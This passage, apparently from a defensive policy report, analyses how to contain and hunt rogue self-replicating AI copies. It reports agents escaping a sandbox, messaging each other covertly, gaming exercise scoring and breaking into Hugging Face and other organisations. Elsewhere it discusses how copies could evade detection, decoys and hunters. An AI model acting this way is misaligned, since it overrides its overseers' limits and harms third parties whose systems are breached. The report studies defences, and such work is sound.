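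Cutting off one machine may not stop an AI agent that holds accounts on many services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants raised this problem at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and called for more work on withdrawing an agent's credentials and permissions. Withdrawing them requires knowing which ones the agent holds. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with break-ins, advises organisations to list every account and key in advance, and to decide what they can isolate without halting their own work. At a hospital or a power company, isolating a system could interrupt an essential service, so security staff also need to know who can approve it.

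Another proposal is to require agents to identify themselves. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe agent IDs as lasting credentials that are attached to an agent's traffic and that the receiving site can verify cryptographically. The team would start with critical infrastructure. A power company could record which agents visited and what they did, and could block any without an ID. This would make it harder for a rogue copy to pass as a customer's software assistant. The system would require agreement among governments, standards bodies, AI companies and infrastructure owners, and the team urges them to negotiate before companies adopt incompatible systems.

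A rogue copy has no reason to carry an ID, so the scheme's value depends on how many legitimate agents carry one. Suppose a site receives 10,000 visits a day from legitimate agents and one from a rogue. If 90% of the legitimate agents carry IDs, the rogue is one of about 1,000 visitors without one. If 99.9% carry them, it is one of 11, few enough for someone to check them all. A rogue copy might still steal an ID or pose as a person using a browser. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore want research on how to prove which program is actually using an ID, and they treat IDs as one source of clues among several.

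### Customer checks and control of chips

A copy that can't break into a suitable machine may try to rent one. Cloud and payment companies can obstruct this by verifying customers' identities, watching for odd behaviour and closing suspicious accounts. The identity checks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests stopped the models of early 2025, but that is weak evidence that they would stop the much stronger models of late 2026.

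A copy could also get around a working check by using a verified customer's stolen account, paying a person to sign up, or finding a company that doesn't check. If 95 of 100 cloud companies check every customer thoroughly, a copy can still rent from the other five, though perhaps at a higher price.

The July intruders did not need to rent a base. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* that they set one up in a publicly accessible coding environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face's investigators found no sign that Modal's own infrastructure had failed. Even the strictest identity check on that customer would have made no difference. To catch this kind of intrusion, cloud companies would have to notice when an established account starts behaving differently, which is harder than checking a customer's identity.

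Governments could go further and control the chips. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued the tools governments would need for such a halt. They mainly had developers in mind, but the same tools could deny GPUs to a rogue copy. They graded each tool's readiness, where "high" means that no technical obstacle remains and "low" means that not even a working prototype exists.

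| Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres regularly | High |
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the data centre, for example with kill switches | High |
| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Location tracking built into the chips | Low |
| Usage limits built into the chips | Low |
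| Monitoring or restricting consumer hardware | Low |
| Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

Barnett and colleagues call these grades preliminary, and the grades cover only the technology. A working system would also need chipmakers, data-centre owners and rival governments to cooperate, and the researchers acknowledge that it would greatly expand international authority over AI. They want tracking to begin soon because it becomes harder as chips spread.

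Using a kill switch on a data centre would also stop every customer's work there, so officials would hesitate unless they knew that a copy was inside. They might then act too late, because in the Palisade experiment a copy could set up a successor elsewhere within an hour. Switching off the whole internet would disrupt even more people. A model whose stolen weights would not work on a stranger's machine (the last row of the table) would suit the problem better, but nobody has built one.

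Chip controls work best against large models that need data-centre GPUs. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave personal computers out of any monitoring scheme, unless capable models have already spread widely or come to need very little computing power. Anthropic's October 2026 experiments with small models on household devices suggest that this exception may soon apply, but nobody tracks the chips in television boxes.

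### How fast and how widely containment must act

The most useful measurements of containment come from work on ordinary worms. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to react to stop a worm from spreading, and how many networks would have to take part. They based the simulations on Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 web servers in fourteen hours in July 2001 by trying random addresses. It took sixteen days for most owners to fix the flaw, so the researchers looked for something faster than patching.

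The researchers compared two methods. In the first, defenders list the addresses of infected machines, and every other machine ignores traffic from those addresses. In the second, called content filtering, defenders find a signature, a string of data that identifies the worm, and drop any traffic that contains it. Reaction time is the time taken to detect an infection, spread the news and switch on the block. The researchers counted a method as fully effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

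With every machine taking part, blocking addresses worked if defenders reacted within 20 minutes. That figure follows from the worm's speed. Code-Red tried 10 addresses a second, and 360,000 of the internet's 2³² possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, about one in 12,000. The number of new infections that each infected machine caused before being cut off was therefore

R = 10 × (360,000 / 2³²) × reaction time in seconds,

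which reaches 1 at about 1,190 seconds, or 20 minutes. A blocked copy goes on running, but it can't add to the population, so for the purposes of R it might as well be dead.

Content filtering allowed two hours, six times as long as address blocking. Starting from one machine, an average outbreak would grow to about 400 machines in that time, but a single signature would then stop all of them, including those nobody had found. Faster worms left much less time under either method. If a worm tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to start blocking addresses within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 minutes to limit it to 10% of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

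Those results assumed that everyone took part. Moore and colleagues then placed the vulnerable machines on a map of the real internet and let only some networks filter traffic, with the same two-hour delay. When 75% of customer networks filtered their own traffic, Code-Red still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. When only the 40 largest internet providers filtered everything that crossed their networks, it reached fewer than 5%. Large providers carry traffic between other networks, so a few of them can cover most routes.

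Starting the filters quickly could not make up for gaps in their coverage. Filters at the 100 largest providers covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines. Against a worm trying 100 addresses a second, they could not guarantee that infections would stay below 18%, even if they started almost instantly. The worm tried so many addresses that it could still spread through the few unfiltered routes.

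Moore and colleagues also discuss throttling, a proposal to limit how often each machine may contact addresses it hasn't contacted before. If every machine did this, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, but they note that its growth would still be exponential. This holds in their model, where infected machines are never cleaned. If owners also evict copies, a tenfold cut in c would reduce R from 2 to 0.2, and the population would die out.

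### What carries over from worms to AI agents

The same basic rule applies to AI agents, so defenders must cut off a copy before it has made one successful successor. At the Palisade experiment's rates, an agent produces a new copy about every 56 minutes. In the illustrative case from the first section, it takes five days. Defenders would therefore have more time than they had with Code-Red, but at the usual speed of detection they would still mostly be too late.

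Filtering, the better of the two methods in 2003, mostly does not work against AI agents. A signature works because every copy of an ordinary worm sends the same data. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm which keeps changing its form could need a separate signature for every infected machine, and that filtering would then do no better than blocking addresses. An agent that writes a new attack for each target poses nearly the same problem. Mittelsteadt and colleagues likewise expect agents to vary their behaviour too much for any one signature to last. Encryption also prevents internet providers from reading most of today's traffic, which makes filtering harder.

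Blocking addresses has become harder too. A machine infected with Code-Red was easy to spot because it tried to connect to ten unfamiliar machines a second. An agent that logs in with a stolen password looks much like the account's owner, and it can work through services that millions of people use. Help Net Security reports that the July intruders kept moving their control channel between public services. A provider that blocked those services would have cut off far more legitimate users than agents.

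The findings about coverage matter even more for agents, because an agent can look for the unguarded 1% of routes that a random worm finds by accident. But some of what an agent needs comes through only a few companies, as internet traffic did in 2003. A handful of companies design the most powerful chips and run the largest clouds, and strict rules at those companies would probably achieve more than the same rules at thousands of small ones. The comparison doesn't hold for small models, which can run almost anywhere.

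### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The 2026 breakouts are the closest thing to a real trial of containment, although they involved test agents rather than AIs copying themselves and running independently. In the Hugging Face case, the models ran in OpenAI's own environment, and cutting an agent off from its model would have stopped it.

OpenAI was running AI agents through a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym and had tried to separate them from the internet and from one another. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, reports that about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had decided that their exercises were impossible and went looking for the answers or for ways to fool the scoring system. They had not originally aimed to attack Hugging Face. Willison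 (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the later dates on OpenAI's side.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents leave notes for one another through an internal service; by late May some can reach the internet | |
| Early July | Staff take the service offline and rebuild it | |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board | |
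| Weekend of 11 July | The attack is under way | Intruders move through several internal clusters |
| 13–16 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face about the attack, unaware of its own part in it | Staff find the intrusion, remove the intruders and publish a notice |
| 19 July | Staff identify the attack on their own service and start revoking credentials | |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks for help revoking stolen Hugging Face credentials and realises that its agents were responsible | Staff reply that they have already revoked them |

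Isolation failed first, with plenty of warning. The sandbox had an opening because agents needed a service to install software. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had appeared more than two months before the breach. The agents' activity then caused an outage in early July. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident*, staff didn't spot the messages or investigate what the agents had been doing. The article argues that the affair could have ended there. Staff rebuilt the service, and the agents found another way to use it within days.

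Hugging Face's defences did not keep the agents out. Over several days the agents carried out about 17,600 actions, changing tactics when something failed. But the damage was small, as the only customer content they reached was five datasets of ExploitGym solutions, and the company found its published software clean. It is hard to say how much the defences limited the damage, because the agents were looking for exactly those solutions. Agents trying to spread through the company's software might have done far more harm with the same access.

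Detection worked much better at the victim than at the source. Hugging Face used AI to sift its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion within about five days of its start. While containing the attack, staff tried to analyse the attack logs with Anthropic's models, but safeguards against misuse blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

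OpenAI had far more information about the agents but took longer. It had not connected them to the attack when Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, and did so four days later only because it asked about the stolen credentials. OpenAI therefore could not have shut the agents down in response to the breach while it was happening. Hugging Face ended the intrusion by removing the agents, rebuilding the affected machines and cancelling credentials. This eviction worked because a competent security team owned the machines.

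OpenAI reports that the guardrails in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. That is plausible but untested, and it raises the question of why the tests had no similar monitoring. Outside scrutiny has also been limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study only 7 to 13 July. Their study therefore leaves out the early warnings in May and most of OpenAI's response.

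### Other breakouts and how long they went unnoticed

Anthropic's models broke out that year without having to defeat a barrier, as OpenAI's agents had, though the difference hardly matters to the victims. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A malicious software package from the tests ended up on 15 systems at a security vendor and elsewhere. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the runs went back to April.

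Outside testers have also had trouble with containment, so the problem was not limited to one company's laboratory. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular as separate from the July intrusion.

The Mitiga co-founder counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and believes the true number is above 80. About half affected an outside party. His company sells help with security incidents, and the higher figure is his own tally, but the delays he lists are striking:

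- One of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days.
- OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened.
- Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

The first delay is a failure to notice, the second runs until the victim was told, and the third ends with confirmation. None of them measures how long a rogue copy would survive, but if a copy that produced one successor every five days ran for 72 days before anyone removed it, R would be about 14. The developers in these cases had the agents' records on their own computers, but defenders facing an escaped copy would not have such records.

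### The October 2026 practices and the organisations they leave out

The US government responded on 16 October with ten voluntary practices for developers, set out in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions or by deliberate sabotage of the model.

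Most of the preventive advice concerns the two inner layers of containment. The agencies tell developers to:

- give agents only the access their task requires;
- use machines once and then discard them;
- limit communication between agents to approved channels;
- send necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict allowlist where possible;
- restrict any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved.

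They also tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in these controls. That is a sensible assumption after July, and a change from treating a sandbox as secure unless somebody is careless.

The later practices deal with shutdown and recovery. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says developers should automatically stop the agents involved, pause similar ones, cancel any credentials they obtained and rebuild the affected systems. Automation matters because people may be too slow, a concern participants raised at NIST's May workshop, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Before restarting, developers should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. If OpenAI had run this check on the May escapes before it restarted the rebuilt service, it might have found that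 agents could still get out.

The agencies wrote their advice after the July case, so it is unsurprising that the advice fits it. Nobody has yet tested the practices as a set, and they are voluntary. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could give them some force in contracts and lawsuits.

The Mitiga co-founder's main objection is that the practices are written for the wrong readers, or at least too few of them. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and none of the victims he lists was doing either when an agent reached it. He also objects that the agencies' list of what to monitor includes the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. The agencies advise developers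 to cancel only the credentials they control, so a victim has to find and cancel the rest. By then its evidence may be gone, because many organisations keep logs for 90 days.

Under the practices, developers should set up a way for outsiders to report incidents, notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff. General advice on hardening is available elsewhere, including from the NSA, and applies whether the intruder is a person or an AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of organisations that deploy or use AI among its subjects for future work.

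Even so, the objection seems right on the most important point. In July the victim detected and ended the intrusion while the developer was still working out what had happened. A plan that has the developer do nearly all the preparation leaves out the potential victims, who may have to act first. They need a contact at each laboratory who answers within hours, logs that are kept for longer than the usual delays, and analysis tools that will process an attack log. These would cost little compared with tracking the world's chips.

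The practices also assume that a developer can stop the agents. In all the 2026 cases described here, the agents came from a known company that could pause its tests. But pausing tests does not stop a copy that is running its own weights on a stranger's machine. Somebody has to find that machine and either persuade its owner to remove the copy or access the machine without permission to remove it.

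## Pursuit: finding and removing rogue copies

Pursuit shortens the time a copy survives (L in the model above) on machines whose owners don't know about the copy or won't remove it. Nobody has yet hunted a rogue population, so the evidence comes from two attempts to clean up ordinary malware, an experiment with decoys, a role-playing exercise for officials, and proposals from policy researchers.

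A hunt has five steps. Suppose a copy is running on a small foreign firm's server. Hunters have to notice it (detection) and work out whether it is a rogue AI, a criminal's tool or something the firm installed itself (attribution). They then need to get into the server (access) and delete the weights, the agent program and anything that would restart them (removal). Finally, they have to check that no copy is left on that server or anywhere else (confirmation).

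The success rates at each step multiply. If hunters detect 70% of copies, get into 80% of the machines running them, and remove the copy from 95% of the machines they enter, they remove 53% of the population. This would lower an R of 2 to 0.94, barely enough to shrink the population, and only if the hunters reach each of those copies before it makes a successor.

### Finding the copies

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against AI hackers into four layers. Defenders can delay the spread of dangerous AI tools, defend targets by hardening them, detect hostile agents, and disrupt those agents by raising their operating costs and disabling them. Pursuit covers detection and disruption.

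In May 2026 Mittelsteadt and colleagues, an overlapping team, argued that governments and companies should prioritize detection. Their main reason is that much of the rest of the pursuit depends on it, since nobody can seize a control server or cut off a GPU without first identifying it. They add that researchers know very little about what hostile agents look like from outside. Officials also have almost no data on how common such agents are, so they can't judge how much to spend on the threat.

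The team also relies on modelling by the researcher Andrew Lohn, which suggests that small improvements in detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chances. A simple example shows why. Suppose an intruder has to get past five barriers, each try at a barrier works one time in ten, and the intruder can keep trying until somebody notices and throws it out. If defenders notice each failed try with probability d, the chance of getting past one barrier is

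0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9d).

If d is zero, the intruder always gets through in the end. If d is 5%, it gets past all five barriers 16% of the time, and if d is 10%, only 4% of the time. This is a good argument for watching networks that have barriers and security staff. The argument is weaker for hunting rogue copies, because many of them have already got in and are running on unwatched machines.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to be harder to spot than ordinary intruders for three reasons. First, their code and behaviour vary, so signatures soon stop working. In 2025, for example, Google documented PROMPTFLUX, malware containing an instruction for the company's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's source code every hour. Second, an agent can keep its activity below the level that sets off alarms. Third, it can use the same tools as the AI assistants that a company's IT staff run.

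Attackers may also spread their work over several companies' models, so that no company sees enough of it to recognise an attack. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. It could see the wider campaign because the hackers used its own product, Claude Code. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which dividing the writing of malicious code between two models raised the success rate from 3%, when the models worked alone, to 43%. A rogue copy that runs its own weights would be even harder to detect, because no AI company handles its requests.

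Their remaining reason is that agents could run thousands of elaborate intrusions at once, in industries and countries that don't normally share warnings. Human hackers can manage only a few at a time, so security teams can give those their full attention. AI can also help defenders. In one exercise the team describes, an AI assistant working with human analysts cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes, though at the replication rates in the Palisade experiment, a copy would already have made a successor by then.

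### Decoys

Rogue copies need computing power, and usually passwords or money to get it. Defenders can exploit this need with honeypots, which are decoys such as fake servers or fake login credentials. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a honeypot, so almost any use of one is suspicious.

Palisade Research has used decoy servers to detect AI agents. Its researchers put the servers on the internet and hid instructions in the text that visitors saw. A language model reads all the text and may follow the instructions, while a person or an ordinary program almost certainly won't. The researchers also timed the replies, since an AI agent answers faster than a person can type. By early 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues report, the decoys had recorded over 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible AI agents, three of which passed both tests. Autonomous hackers were apparently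 rare then, at least among intruders interested in cheap, exposed servers. The figures can't show how many agents went after better targets or noticed the trap.

To catch rogue AIs in particular, Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys around GPU clusters, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. AI companies could also plant fake model weight files. They call the idea speculative and say nobody has worked out how to tell a rogue agent from one that a person is directing.

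Decoys are better at revealing that a population of rogue copies exists than at finding each copy. Suppose one in every 100 hosts that a copy might try is a decoy. In the illustrative case from the first section, a copy tries two hosts a day for ten days, so it has about an 18% chance of touching a decoy. But 100 such copies would together touch about two decoys a day, and somebody would soon notice. Each visit gives hunters an address to investigate, although that address may belong to another victim whose machine the copy is using as a relay.

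A decoy also has to fool the agent that finds it. In the largest study of decoys, all 120 professional testers who explored a network containing honeypots interacted with them, even when the researchers had warned them. This result is encouraging, but it comes from human testers. An AI agent could check every server against known signs of a decoy, and once a programmer builds that check into a popular agent program, everyone who uses the program has it. An agent that recognises a decoy can also feed it false clues. Decoys also can't reveal a dormant copy, because it doesn't interact with them.

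### Deciding whose agent it is

Security staff can remove an intruder from their own machines without knowing who sent it. Attribution matters more when hunters have to enter other people's machines, especially abroad, where the local government might mistake the hunt for an attack.

Smith and colleagues ran the "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. The participants, a mix of current and former US officials and policy analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers. In the first half of the scenario, an unknown attacker had taken over self-driving cars, drones and infrastructure, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. By then the agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

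During the first half, participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they would treat the incident as an act of war and prepare to block a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would be damaging, and waiting would give the agents time to spread.

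Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They chose to strengthen the defences of infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Defenders can begin the first two, hardening and containment, before they know whom they are fighting. Participants turned to counterattacking the AI only after they knew what it was, and even then they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

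The exercise's designers wrote the uncertainty and the one-week wait into the story, so it doesn't measure how long attribution takes. But OpenAI took four days to link its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that attribution could take several days. That is a long time if a population of rogue copies doubles every week, as in the illustrative case.

### Getting in and removing the copy

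Two attempts to remove ordinary malware had very different results. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows, and somebody released a second worm, Welchia, to remove it. Welchia broke into computers through the same flaw. The news site OODA Loop reported at the time that it tried to delete Blaster, download Microsoft's patch and restart the computer. Welchia also kept spreading, and the traffic slowed networks dramatically, with Air Canada among the victims.

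The best-documented damage was to the US Navy. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services came to a near standstill on 50,000 of the Navy's computers. The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out but did not detect Welchia, which infected thousands of machines before the antivirus company Symantec issued an update. The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch, which would have kept out both worms, and had planned to install it that week.

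The Navy told IT World Canada that the worm had reached only the unclassified part of the network, and that reports of it going offline were wrong. In *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), the security researcher Nicholas Weaver repeated a report that three-quarters of the network had been unusable, but this figure is second-hand and may be too high. Weaver thought the case against "defensive worms" was now settled.

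Welchia may have done more harm a month later. On 23 September the US State Department's system for checking visa applicants stopped for nine hours after detecting a virus, and no American consulate could issue a visa. Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reports that officials did not publicly name the virus, but told embassies they had found Welchia at one facility. In 2004 somebody released a new version of Welchia, also called Nachi, which carried a political message according to eWeek's *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message*. Once a self-spreading hunter is released, other people can obtain and change it.

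The removal of PlugX from American computers went much better. PlugX is malware that gives an intruder remote control of a Windows machine, and hackers working for the Chinese government had used a version of it since at least 2014. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia found the server they used to control the infected computers. By July 2024 French police had taken over the hackers' infrastructure, Courthouse News reports. PlugX had a built-in command to delete its files, stop running and erase itself, so the French police and the FBI could send that command.

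The FBI first tested the command and confirmed that it did not disturb legitimate programs or collect the contents of people's files. A court in Pennsylvania then issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI told owners only afterwards, through their internet providers. According to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*, the FBI feared that an early warning would let the hackers adjust.

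| | Welchia, 2003 | PlugX removal, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Broke in through a Windows flaw | Used the malware's own control system |
| Machines affected | Any machine with the flaw, infected or not | Only machines that already had PlugX |
| Spread by itself | Yes | No |
| Permission | None | Nine court warrants |
| End | Nobody could call it back | The last warrant expired |

The PlugX removal was probably safer mainly because the FBI sent its command only to machines that already had the malware, and nothing the FBI sent could spread to other machines. If the command had proved faulty, the FBI could have stopped sending it. The warrants limited the operation and made somebody accountable for it, but a warrant would not have reduced the traffic Welchia generated.

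Hunters could not easily repeat this against a rogue AI. The police could use PlugX's control server because the malware accepted commands from it. A copy that runs its own weights may have no such server, and nobody will have built in a command that makes it delete itself. The nearest equivalent might be a hidden instruction like those in Palisade's decoys, which worked on a few agents but might not work on a cautious one. Otherwise, hunters need the machine owner's password, the cloud company's help or a flaw to exploit. The patches and access checks that keep rogue copies out can also stop hunters from exploiting a flaw, and a rogue copy might close the flaw after it gets in.

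A rogue AI population could also change faster than PlugX, which hardly changed in the eleven months between the discovery of the PlugX server and the first American warrant. A rogue population could have gone through many generations in that time. The American operation also covered only American computers, while PlugX had turned up in more than 170 countries, according to Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware*.

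### Checking that nothing remains

An owner who finds an intruder can wipe the machine and rebuild it from clean software, as Hugging Face did. Hunters can seldom wipe somebody else's machine without destroying the owner's data. They usually have to delete the files they recognise as the rogue AI's and hope they have found them all.

Even very reliable removal is likely to miss some copies when there are many machines. Suppose hunters try to remove 4,258 rogue copies, the same as the number of PlugX removals, and each removal has a 99.9% chance of working. On average about four copies survive, and there is only a 1.4% chance that none do. A few leftover copies of PlugX mattered little once the police controlled the server, but leftover rogue copies could start spreading again. If R is still 2 and the hunters stop, the population has about an 88% chance of recovering, and four survivors would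 grow back to the original number in about ten weeks.

Hunters also cannot easily establish that they have found every copy. If they inspect 10,000 machines chosen at random and find no copies, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 machines are infected. Among a billion machines, that could still mean 300,000 copies. The calculation also assumes that inspections never miss a copy, which is doubtful if the copy is dormant or well hidden. Malware gangs have returned after police takedowns that looked complete. Hunters of rogue AI would therefore have to keep searching long after the last sighting, or secure machines so that surviving copies could no longer enter them.

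### Hunter AI and digital vermin

People are probably too slow to hunt copies that can reproduce within an hour, so some researchers have considered using AI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival or the US government. He considers specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse. The AI tools come in two kinds, which he calls digital vermin and hunter/killer AI.

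Digital vermin would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving the rogue AI less to run on. Vermeer credits the concept to his RAND colleague Edward Geist and compares it to releasing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. The vermin would have to break into computers and keep changing themselves to withstand the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it.

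In the model above, vermin would mostly lower c, since a copy short of computing power can try fewer hosts. They would hardly affect a dormant copy, which needs very little computing power. They would also slow the machines down for their owners. Welchia did that by accident, but vermin would be designed to do it, could evolve, and might be impossible to stop. Approval seems unlikely while any other option remains.

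Hunter/killer AI would search for rogue copies and delete them. Vermeer lists three things it would need: the skill to break into computers and stay there, the ability to beat an adaptable opponent with plenty of computing power, and reliable human control. He suspects that the last two may be incompatible. A rogue AI can act without approval, so if the hunter has to wait an hour for a person to approve each move, copies that can reproduce within that hour will stay ahead of it. Letting the hunter choose its own targets and methods would mean releasing a second AI with advanced hacking skills and little supervision. Another AI could act as a guardrail, but Vermeer notes that this might also restrict the hunter too much for it to win.

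The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes the worry more concrete, because OpenAI's agents went far beyond their exercises. Those agents were not hunting rogue AI, and some of their safeguards were off. But a hunter would need similar skills and would work on the open internet, where a mistake would immediately affect other people.

Vermeer also sees an advantage for the hunters. A rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered machines while defenders tried to stop it, whereas the hunters could have whole data centres. He thinks this might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunters under control, provided an AI's ability depends on how much computing power it has.

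That condition probably holds for some parts of a hunt. More computing power would let hunters sift more network records and look for flaws on more machines at once. It would not get them a judge's permission or a foreign firm's cooperation, or help them inspect a machine that sends out nothing unusual. The hunters' advantage in computing power would also shrink if the rogue AI broke into large cloud accounts.

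Vermeer imagines the hunter spreading from machine to machine, the feature that did so much harm in Welchia. A safer design would keep the hunter in its own data centre and let it enter only machines that an owner, a cloud company or a court had approved. It could still look for copies at full speed and propose targets, and people could approve machines in groups, as the PlugX warrants did. This hunter would be easier to switch off, but it would miss every machine that nobody had approved.

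### Shutting down the internet or the electronics

Vermeer's other options don't require finding individual copies. Shutting down the internet would stop copies from spreading and coordinating. He examines three ways to shut it down.

| Method | What officials would do | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes by which others reach them | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and an AI might set up routes through smaller networks |
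| Domain names | Shut down the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Stored records would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Physical links | Disconnect exchange points, where networks meet, and undersea cables | There are over 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, besides private and satellite links |

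Vermeer thinks the domain-name method might be the most practical, because 12 organisations run the root servers and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But domain names exist for people's convenience, so a capable AI could manage without them. Physical disconnection would be harder to get around. Cutting the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but never all of it. Any of these methods would also disrupt banking, public safety and the control of infrastructure.

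Even a perfect internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Existing copies would keep running, and somebody would have to remove them without using the internet to coordinate. In the illustrative case, suppose the shutdown comes when there are 8,000 copies and brings c to zero, and existing copies last ten more days on average. The population would still take about three months to fall to a single copy. It might take longer, because a shutdown also cuts off the hunters. Nobody could have sent the PlugX command to 4,258 computers without a network. Vermeer suggests sending in AI tools first and then shutting down the internet to limit further spread. People on site would then have to finish any remaining hunting.

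The last option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from nuclear warheads exploding in space. It creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. But buildings weaken it, and a building with metal siding and no windows cuts its strength to a tenth. The data centres that officials would most want to hit may be among the better shielded.

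One nuclear explosion produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers might fire back, because the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI, while an AI with shielded machines or backups kept running. Vermeer considers this method an absolute last resort and doubts that the conditions for using it could ever all hold at once.

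Vermeer's analysis is preliminary and rests on reasoning, not tests. He finds AI tools more promising than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, though highly speculative. He concludes that no existing option is likely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, and therefore emphasises prevention and plans made with other countries before a crisis. With such plans, officials could take smaller steps, such as cutting power to one group of data centres, if they knew which ones the copies were using.

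## How each defence selects among rogue systems

Hunters remove the copies they can find, so the remaining copies are harder to find on average. This is why pursuit is usually thought to breed better evasion. Hardening may have a similar effect, because a patch stops some copies and spares others, which could favour copies that are better at breaking into systems. Selection is therefore a reason to avoid hunting in particular only if hunting selects more strongly than hardening, or for something worse. Nobody has observed a rogue population change under attack, so the evidence here comes from evolutionary theory, experiments on very small language models, and calculations with the spread model from the first section.

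### Would rogue AI evolve?

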